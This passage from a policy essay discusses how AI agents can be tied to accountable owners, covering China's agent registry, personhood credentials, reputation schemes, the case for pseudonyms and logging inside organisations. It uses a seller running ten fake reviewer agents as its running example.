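He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, describe a Chinese national system that gives an agent a verified owner while hiding the owner's name from the services the agent uses. For an individual, it works like this:

1. The owner passes a face check once with the identity service of the Ministry of Public Security, the police ministry. The ministry sends a reference number, but no name, to another state body, the State Information Center.
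2. The owner links each agent to this number. The Center records the link and issues a credential confirming that the agent has a verified owner.
3. When a service demands proof, the agent generates it from the credential, and the service keeps a record.
4. To trace the agent, a legal authority compels the Center to hand over the reference number and then compels the ministry to match it to a name.

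The ministry holds the names and the Center separately holds the information about agents, so a thief or corrupt official with access to only one of them could not connect an agent to a person.

On the forum, the seller's ten agents would appear under ten addresses, each with a verified owner. Neither the readers nor the operator could tell from the credentials that all ten had the same owner. A "verified owner" badge might make things worse, because readers could mistake ten verified agents for ten verified people. The Center could see that all ten share a reference number. However, when agents work under a parent agent and share its cryptographic key, the services they use can link them.

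He and colleagues designed the system to trace harm, not to count opinions. They argue that monitoring, reputation and safeguards have value, but that a victim of fraud also needs a reliable path from the harmful act to a legally responsible person. One drawback is that victims can't find that person themselves. Forums also lose some power to enforce their rules, because a banned owner can return with a new agent. The Center can cut off all of an owner's agents at once, but who may request this and how an owner can appeal are unsettled.

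| Who could learn that the ten agents share a controller? | Reader | Forum's operator | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent IDs | Only if the IDs display the user or a common parent agent | The same, unless the operator has wider access to the IDs | The deployer, if one customer account runs all ten |
| Personhood credentials | Only if the operator tells them | Yes, on its own site and without a name | Not from the credentials |
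| Chinese registry | No | No, except for agents sharing a key | The State Information Center; a legal authority can add the name |

Reid and colleagues recommend binding agents to owners so that other agents and online services can detect when several agents belong to one owner. A rating system could then ignore the praise that A, B and C gave to D. A registry could show readers the same connection by giving all of an owner's agents the same code within one discussion and a different code elsewhere. Readers would see that the seller's ten agents belong together but would not learn his name or be able to follow him to another discussion.

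### When the agent behind a name changes

Some developers want agents to earn reputations, as sellers do on eBay. Hu and colleagues argued in May 2026 that reputation can't discipline an agent. It works on people because the same person comes back, behaves in roughly the same way and dislikes losing standing, and none of this is guaranteed for an agent.

Suppose an agent called KettleGuide has 2,000 good ratings. Its operator then switches to a cheaper model and tells it to favour whichever kettle pays the highest commission, but keeps the same name and ratings. If the ratings later collapse, the operator can delete KettleGuide and start again under a new name at almost no cost. Punishing the agent itself achieves little, because the underlying model doesn't learn from use and the operator can erase the agent's memory.

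Hu and colleagues cite a mathematical result by Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund that reputation can sustain cooperation between strangers only if the chance of knowing a stranger's record is greater than the cost of helping divided by the benefit. If a favour costs the giver $2 and is worth $8 to the receiver, that chance must exceed 25%. When cheats can keep returning under new names, people know fewer strangers' records, and cooperation can fail.

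The objection is convincing when a score is attached only to a name. As a partial remedy, Hu and colleagues suggest binding an agent's identity cryptographically to its model, instructions, tools and memory, so that any change resets its reputation. This would expose the switch at KettleGuide, but it would also penalise an honest operator who fixed a mistake in the instructions. It also would not show which agents share an operator, because the seller could give each of its ten agents different instructions, and two strangers' agents would look alike if they used the same default settings.

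A simpler answer is to put the duties on the owner. Companies replace their staff and suppliers, but a bad reputation still affects their conduct because their owners lose money. Hu and colleagues accept that holding the operator accountable works when the operator can be identified. They expect this to become harder as agents delegate to other agents, leaving a person to take the blame for actions she barely controls. They also think some agents will have no owner. They discuss a proposal by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib for an "A-corp", a legal entity that people would own and AIs would run, and that could hold property and be sued.

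When one party speaks through many personas, the agents usually have an owner, although agents without owners may become a serious problem. The seller chose to run ten reviewers, and replacing the model behind one of them doesn't change who made that choice. Even AISI, which had not intended any deception, could trace the fake reviewers to its own test.

The harder problem is finding the right owner. He and colleagues expect a black market in verified identities, like those that other real-name systems have produced. Someone could take money to pass the face check once and then link any number of a stranger's agents to their own identity. A trace would correctly identify the person who passed the check, but investigators would still have to find out who paid.

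### The case for pseudonyms

Some owners have good reasons to hide their names. A nurse who uses an agent to publish evidence of unsafe staffing could lose her job if the hospital found out. Other owners may not want to give their legal name to every website their agent visits. South Korea once required large websites to verify the identities of people who posted comments. In 2011 hackers stole the details of about 35 million users of two popular services there, and in 2012 the Constitutional Court struck down the requirement.

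Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, argue that agents should generally tell platforms whom they act for. But where a person could have visited a site anonymously, they think her agent should be able to prove, without naming her, that someone authorised it. This seems right, and the cryptography behind personhood credentials could make it possible. However, it can't hide what the agent does, and He and colleagues point out that an agent that books one household's appointments reveals who its owner is.

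Whether a scheme is safe depends on who the owner needs protection from. The Chinese registry would help keep the nurse's name from the forum and from a private employer, but not from a state that can compel both agencies. As He and colleagues acknowledge, only law and procedure prevent an improper trace, nobody has to tell the person traced, and no oversight body can currently combine the two agencies' logs to check a complete trace. They accept that a cryptographic design, in which several bodies must cooperate to reveal a name, would resist abuse better.

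They also write that nobody should deploy such a system where courts can't restrain the tracing authority, but they decline to judge whether China's courts can. Some of them built and operate the system, and the lead author's company owns part of the venture that runs it. A whistleblower with evidence against the Chinese government would be unwise to rely on the system.

Wikipedia shows how a community can allow second accounts without allowing fake agreement. An editor may use one to work on a sensitive subject without connecting it to her usual name, or to protect her main account on a public computer. She may not use it to fake support in a dispute or vote twice. A small group of trusted volunteers can inspect technical records when they suspect abuse.

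A code that changes with each discussion would follow the same principle, since it would not link the nurse's posts about staffing to her posts about gardening. It would still harm some people, such as those who return to a discussion under a new name to escape harassment, so a forum would need a way to grant exceptions.

### What is in use at the end of 2026

Companies have made more progress in connecting agents than in identifying their owners. Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, audited 22 large technology and AI companies in October. Sixteen used the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools and data, in their own products. Five used Agent2Agent, which connects agents to each other. Under Agent2Agent, each agent has a public "card" describing what it can do and how to reach it, but the agent's operator writes it.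 Kochar and colleagues also warn that a user may know only the orchestrator she gave a task to, and that agents further down the chain may have no information about whose task it is.

Payment companies are further ahead, since a bank card is already linked to a customer. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard launched Agent Pay in Australia in January 2026. The service lets the shop and the banks recognise that an agent made a purchase for the cardholder. This helps when an agent buys the wrong product, but it doesn't identify who is behind ten agents that recommend the same product.

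Reid and colleagues found in August that, for agents on the open internet, the technical standards were mature but no widely trusted body issued the credentials. Let's Encrypt helped solve a similar problem with website encryption by issuing free certificates automatically. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, already issues a form of personhood credential to people who let it scan their irises.

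The Chinese system was in internal testing when He and colleagues described it in July, with a public launch scheduled for the third quarter of 2026. They reported no figures on its use, and no Chinese law then required owners to link their agents. None of these systems alone would show an ordinary reader that ten agents have the same owner.

### Records and named owners inside organisations

An organisation can make its own agents traceable without waiting for a global registry. Reid and colleagues recommend that it:

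- log each agent's actions, its messages to other agents and its intermediate results;
- give every running copy a separate ID, since copies of one agent are otherwise hard to tell apart;
- name a person who is responsible for each agent's set-up and behaviour;
- give agents their own permissions instead of letting them share accounts or borrow an employee's login;
- make sure that stopping an orchestrator also stops the agents it started.

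Suppose a customer complains that the kettle shop's engineer persona promised a ten-year guarantee that doesn't exist. With good logs, the shop could trace whether the false promise first appeared in the engineer's reply, the cook's earlier answer or the developer's instructions. Sometimes, though, the harm comes from a combination of steps that were each reasonable. Reid and colleagues therefore advise organisations to decide beforehand who will be accountable for the result.

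Logs are only part of accountability. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, reviewed how several disciplines use the word and found a shared core meaning, in which one party explains its conduct to another, who can question the explanation, judge it and impose consequences. The customer can't question a log, so she needs someone at the shop who must reply to her and has the power to refund her money and correct the instructions.

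The shop should also record which personas each customer saw together and who wrote the personas' instructions. Even complete logs for the cook, the engineer and the bargain hunter, if kept separately, might not show that a customer received all three recommendations on one page, as if they were independent.
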